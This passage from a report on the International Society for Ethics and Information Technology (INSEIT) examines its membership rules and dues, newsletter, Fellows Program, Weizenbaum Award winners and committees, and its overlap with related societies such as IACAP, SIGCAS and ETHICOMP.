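The choice of publisher thus seems to depend on the host and its contacts rather than on any standing agreement. *Ethics and Information Technology* invites outside scholars to propose and edit collections of papers on a topic, and future CEPE organisers can apply on the same terms as anyone else. The organisers in Turku have so far promised only unnamed "international journals, connected to the conference", and the University of Turku's *Proceedings* leaves open whether people who did not attend will have access to the proceedings.

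## Who belongs to INSEIT, what does it offer them, and how does it compare with other societies?

Anyone interested in the ethics of information technology can join INSEIT without a degree, publication or sponsor. Members can vote, stand for office and win the society's main award. Non-members can also access most of what INSEIT produces, including its newsletter.

### Members and dues

In its bylaws, INSEIT refers to "four types of members" and then lists five:

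- Founding members helped to set up the society.
- Regular members have paid dues within the past twelve months.
- Student members have also paid within that time, and they attend an accredited university.
- Honorary members belong for life, after a vote by the membership to recognise their contribution to the field.
- Gratis members have asked the board to waive their fees, and a majority of the board has agreed.

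The drafters probably added one of the classes late and forgot to change the number.

Members of every class can vote in elections, but only members who have paid their dues may vote at the society's meetings. Read literally, this rule would bar gratis members, who pay nothing, and perhaps honorary members from voting at meetings. The drafters more likely wanted to exclude people who were behind with their payments.

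The board can end the membership of anyone who goes a year without paying. Members who want to leave must resign in writing, and they get no refund.

The Philosophy Documentation Center still collects the dues, which in 2008 were $60, or $25 for students. It had just begun to take payments online that year, so people no longer had to post or fax a form to Virginia. Its website, PDCnet, now offers twelve-month memberships to individuals, students and institutions, but its description of these categories lists no prices, so the 2008 rates may be well out of date. Institutional membership also seems inconsistent with the bylaws, which open the society only to "individuals", and it is unclear whether an institution that joined could vote.

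INSEIT doesn't appear to have published a membership figure. Its website has profiles of members, but these are a poor guide to how many people belong today. The profile *Moor James*, for example, covers honours and posts from 2010 to 2013, and the society may well have left up the pages of people whose membership lapsed years ago.

### The newsletter

INSEIT called its newsletter a quarterly in 2008, and that year's summer issue was volume 8, number 3. If each volume covered a calendar year, the first volume came out in 2001, when the first board took office.

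The summer 2008 issue reads like a letter among people who mostly knew one another. Four of its nineteen pages were an interview with Rafael Capurro, a philosopher who works on information ethics, about his career and his taste for Haruki Murakami's novels. Keith Miller wrote an obituary of Brian O'Connell, a lawyer and computer scientist who had led a related engineering society. Maria Bottis reported on a seminar on information law in Corfu, giving nearly as much space to the boat trip, the food and the nightclub as to the papers. She also advertised the next year's CEPE conference, which she would host there. The rest was new books, calls for papers and members' news.

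The format has barely changed. *PLEASE DISTRIBUTE THE NEWSLETTER OF INSEIT?* (Bottis, 2026) lists the contents of the Winter 2026 issue as a "member spotlight" interview with Judith Simon, a report on the Rome conference, members' news, books and calls for papers. But the newsletter no longer seems to be quarterly, since INSEIT announced only that one issue on its *News & Events* page between January and October 2026.

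Bottis sent her email to an outside mailing list and asked its managers to pass the newsletter on to their own members. The newsletter may attract new members to INSEIT, but anyone can download it from the society's website without joining.

The society's news page is also free to read. Of the eight items that INSEIT posted there from 12 January to 12 October 2026, seven advertised outside events, including a school for PhD students on Lake Como and a workshop in Toulouse on checking legal reasoning by computer. Only the item about the newsletter concerned INSEIT's own work. The page is useful in a field whose scholars work in many different departments.

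### The Fellows Program

INSEIT's Fellows Program pairs people at the start of their careers with senior scholars for a year. The first four fellows began in 2008:

- Mariarosaria Taddeo, a doctoral student at the University of Padua, studied trust in online and distributed systems.
- Antonino Vaccaro, a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether internet providers have a moral duty to treat all traffic alike.
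- Two master's students at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee worked on privacy online and on informed consent in internet research.

Luciano Floridi mentored Taddeo and Vaccaro, while Miller and Philip Brey mentored one student each. All three mentors were on INSEIT's board, and the society paid mentors as well as fellows.

Taddeo has since become a well-known scholar in the field. In 2015 she published *Information Societies, Ethical Enquiries* with Elizabeth Buchanan, who had been INSEIT's co-director during Taddeo's fellowship. Little of her success can be credited to the programme, though, because she already belonged to a research group on information ethics at Oxford, where Floridi worked.

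The programme continued for at least a few years. According to INSEIT's *2019 Weizenbaum award* (2019), Herman Tavani mentored a doctoral student in it between 2009 and 2011. A later cohort started in 2024, when INSEIT (2024) awarded three fellowships of $1,000 each. Thomas Papikinos planned to work on the ethics of using computers to find new uses for existing drugs. Ioanna Mazi chose AI that tailors content for students and tourists, and Konstantinos Konstantis, from the University of Athens, chose the ethics of engineering and AI.

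Papikinos and Mazi were doctoral students at Ionian University (2024), which announced their selection as fellows on its website. Bottis, one of the three people who chose the fellows, teaches there. Similarly, two of the four fellows in 2008 came from Buchanan's school in Milwaukee. The likeliest explanation is that students hear about a small programme from the person who runs it. INSEIT hasn't said how many people applied in either year, so it is unclear whether the local candidates faced much competition.

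Some of the 2024 group may not have finished. When INSEIT announced the Winter 2026 newsletter, it mentioned reports from "the two Greek INSEIT fellows", Konstantis and Mazi, but did not mention Papikinos. He may have withdrawn or not sent a report in time.

In January 2026, INSEIT's *FELLOWSHIP ANNOUNCEMENT* (2026) invited applications for two fellowships in 2026–2027. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and academics in their first year on a faculty could apply with a two-page research proposal. Each fellow gets a senior member as a mentor, a year's free membership and $1,000. INSEIT also waives the conference fee for fellows who speak at CEPE in Turku in May 2027. In return, fellows must write two reports for the society and a short paper for its website and newsletter.

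The terms are harder on fellows than they look. INSEIT pays the $1,000 stipend only on completion, and the final report is due on 1 September 2027, so a fellow who goes to Turku will have to pay for the flight months before the stipend arrives. The society will also withhold the money if "either party" fails to meet its responsibilities, so a fellow could do all the work and still lose the stipend because of a careless mentor.

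INSEIT promised to tell applicants the result by 1 August 2026, and the fellowships were due to start a month later. By 1 December it had not named any fellows on its news page. It posted nothing there between mid-May and 9 October. In 2024 it had announced the fellows in July. It may have made the appointments without publicising them or not found suitable candidates.

The programme's cost gives a rough idea of INSEIT's scale. Two stipends come to $2,000, equal to the dues of 34 regular members at the 2008 rate. A society with a few dozen paying members could afford that, and INSEIT may also have income from conferences or gifts.

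### The Weizenbaum Award

INSEIT's board created the Weizenbaum Award in 2008, a few months after the death of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His family let the society use his name. In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that looked for patterns in what people typed and replied like a psychotherapist. He was shocked that many users took the program seriously and confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgement. Someone who hands a decision to a computer has still made a choice that affects other people.

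According to INSEIT's *WEIZENBAUM AWARD* page, the society gives the award every two years to someone who has made "significant contributions" to information and computer ethics through "research, service, and vision". The winner receives $500 and usually gives a lecture at CEPE. The President, a director and a board member form the award committee, which can consider outside nominations or propose its own candidate. Winners must be INSEIT members when they receive the award.

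| Year | Winner | Office in INSEIT |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Terrell Bynum | None known |
| 2010 | Donald Gotterbarn | None known |
| 2011 | Keith Miller | On the board by 2008; President since 2020 |
| 2013 | Luciano Floridi | Board member, 2006–2010 |
| 2015 | Deborah Johnson | President, 2001–2003 |
| 2017 | James Moor | President, 2004–2007 |
| 2019 | Herman Tavani | President, 2008–2011 |
| 2020 | Rafael Capurro | None known |
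| 2022 | Philip Brey | President, 2016–2019 |
| 2025 | Frances Grodzinsky | On the board in 2008 |

The evidence for the later winners is mostly better. INSEIT itself announced the awards to Tavani and Johnson, the latter in *Deborah Johnson is the 2015 recipient of the Weizenbaum Award* (2015). The University of Pretoria reported Capurro's award in *Department of Information Science research associate presented with Weizenbaum Award for 2020* (2021), published shortly after the Hamburg conference. Bynum's award has a weaker source, a biographical profile in Marquis Millennium's *Millennium Magazine*. East Tennessee State University, where Gotterbarn taught, includes the prize among his honours in *Gotterbarn receives ACM award* (2018) but gives no year. The dates for Gotterbarn, Miller and Moor are the least certain in the table.

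INSEIT has not kept strictly to its two-year schedule. If the dates are right, it gave three awards in its first three years, and the 2020 prize came a year after Tavani's.

Seven of the ten winners have served on INSEIT's board. Five of them have been President, and Charles Ess is the only one of the six presidents who has not won the award. Four of the five won after their presidencies ended, while Miller won about nine years before his began.

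The membership rule does little to explain this. Winners must be members only when they receive the prize, so an outsider could win and then join before the ceremony. Who sits on the committee probably matters more. INSEIT's *Philip Brey is the Winner of the 2022 Weizenbaum Award* (2022) lists Bottis, Miller and Tavani as that year's committee. Two of them had already won the award, and the winner they chose, Brey, had been President immediately before Miller. Tavani had also served on the committee for 2015, when the award went to Johnson, the society's first President.

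These choices were unsurprising on merit, since Johnson wrote the field's best-known textbook and Moor's idea of the policy vacuum is still a standard starting point. Other societies have honoured several of the same people. SIGCAS, the computers and society group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave Moor its prize in 2003, according to the interview in its *Making A Difference Award (2003)*. Gotterbarn has also won that prize, and Bynum holds a lifetime achievement award from IACAP. Founding INSEIT does not guarantee its prize, since Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed the society with Johnson, has not won it.

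Still, an award for the whole field is weaker when officers choose the winner from past officers. There may also be few candidates. INSEIT's *Luciano Floridi* (2014) mentions three for the award he won. An outside judge on the committee would make the result more convincing at no cost to the society.

Grodzinsky, the latest winner, is a computer scientist whose subjects include open source software and the responsibility of developers. INSEIT describes her as a founding member of the society in *Frances Grodzinsky is the Winner of the 2025 Weizenbaum Award* (2025). Nominations for the next award closed on 15 September 2026, according to INSEIT's *Call for Nominations for the 2027 Weizenbaum Award* (2026), and the winner will receive it in Turku. INSEIT had not announced a winner by 1 December, which is normal, since it announced both Tavani's and Grodzinsky's awards in the January before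 the conference.

### INSEIT and its neighbours

Several other bodies cover parts of INSEIT's subject. The Society for Philosophy and Technology, which dates from 1976, holds conferences on the same two-year, transatlantic pattern as CEPE but has a much wider scope. The call for its 2009 meeting, which INSEIT printed in its newsletter, listed fourteen tracks. One covered the philosophy and ethics of information technology, and others covered topics as different as nanotechnology and environmental philosophy.

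The International Center for Information Ethics (ICIE), which Capurro started in 1999, is closer in subject but came from a different tradition. Capurro had worked for a German producer of scientific databases, and his philosophical background was in Husserl and Heidegger. He told INSEIT's newsletter in 2008 that the "center" was really a network, with some 300 members. That number is hard to compare with a society's paid membership. Only 20 people took part in the ICIE's symposium in Karlsruhe that year.

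The ICIE gave more attention than INSEIT to countries outside Europe and North America. In February 2007 it joined two universities in organising the first African conference on information ethics, in Pretoria, with UNESCO's patronage and funding from the South African government. INSEIT has held every CEPE conference so far in Europe or the United States.

IACAP covers computing and philosophy broadly, including questions about minds and logic that lie outside ethics. INSEIT is the older organisation, since Tavani was INSEIT's liaison on IACAP's steering committee while IACAP was still forming. IACAP meets every year and gives a regular prize for original research, the Herbert Simon Award. Its *Call for Nominations* lists a winner for every year from 2016 to 2025 except 2020, including Carissa Véliz of Oxford in 2021. INSEIT has no such prize. It supports people at the start of their careers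 and honours others for a lifetime's work, but has no award for people in mid-career.

SIGCAS and the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) belong to large professional bodies, the ACM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE SSIT's *join ssit* describes the IEEE as the world's largest organisation for technology professionals. SSIT can recruit from the IEEE's engineers, and it holds a symposium every year. INSEIT has no parent organisation to recruit from and relies on universities for its office. But philosophers and lawyers can join INSEIT without going through an engineering body, and INSEIT doesn't need a parent organisation's approval for its plans.

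ETHICOMP, which began in 1995, is a conference series with a steering committee rather than a society that people join.

INSEIT has no journal of its own. The Society for Philosophy and Technology has *Techné*, the ICIE launched the *International Review of Information Ethics* in 2004 as a free, peer-reviewed online journal, and SSIT and SIGCAS each have a periodical. A journal gives people a reason to pay dues even in years without a conference. INSEIT has partly made up for this through its members' work on other journals. Tavani helped edit four special issues of *Ethics and Information Technology* and six of the SIGCAS quarterly, *Computers and Society*, with papers from CEPE conferences.

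Miller had a similar position at SSIT. *Keith Miller named editor of international professional journal* (2007), from the University of Illinois Springfield, where he then taught, reports his appointment as editor of SSIT's magazine. All these bodies have had people in common with INSEIT.

| Body | Form | Someone it has shared with INSEIT |
|---|---|---|
| Society for Philosophy and Technology | Society | Brey co-directed its 2009 conference and was on INSEIT's board in 2008 |
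| ICIE | Network | Michael Nagenborg worked closely with Capurro from 2005 and joined INSEIT's board in 2014 |
| IACAP | Society | Floridi was its President while on INSEIT's board |
| ETHICOMP | Conference series | Katleen Gabriels chairs its steering committee and is on INSEIT's board |
| SIGCAS | Group within the ACM | Tavani was its secretary and treasurer |
| SSIT | Society within the IEEE | Miller edited its magazine and was on INSEIT's board by 2008 |

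These bodies share so many people that they are not really rivals. The overlap has helped INSEIT find conference partners and places to publish papers, which a small society could not easily have paid for. But it also means INSEIT depends on people who have several other organisations to look after.

Unlike the other groups, INSEIT has both a formal membership and a single concern, the normative questions about information technology. The two philosophical societies cover much more, the engineering groups also deal with matters such as health and environmental safety, and ETHICOMP has no members. The difference is narrow, and a scholar who already belongs to IACAP and attends ETHICOMP might see no need for a third organisation.

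Newer groups give young researchers still more choice. The Society for the Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence started in Rome in 2025, the year CEPE met there. Yale University's Digital Ethics Center planned its first symposium for 16 October 2026, with early-career researchers as the main speakers, and INSEIT advertised it. INSEIT's bylaws already cover AI, and its last conference was about AI, so it doesn't need to change its purpose to compete. It would be more useful to publish its dues and the names of its current fellows, which a student deciding where to spend $25 would want to know.
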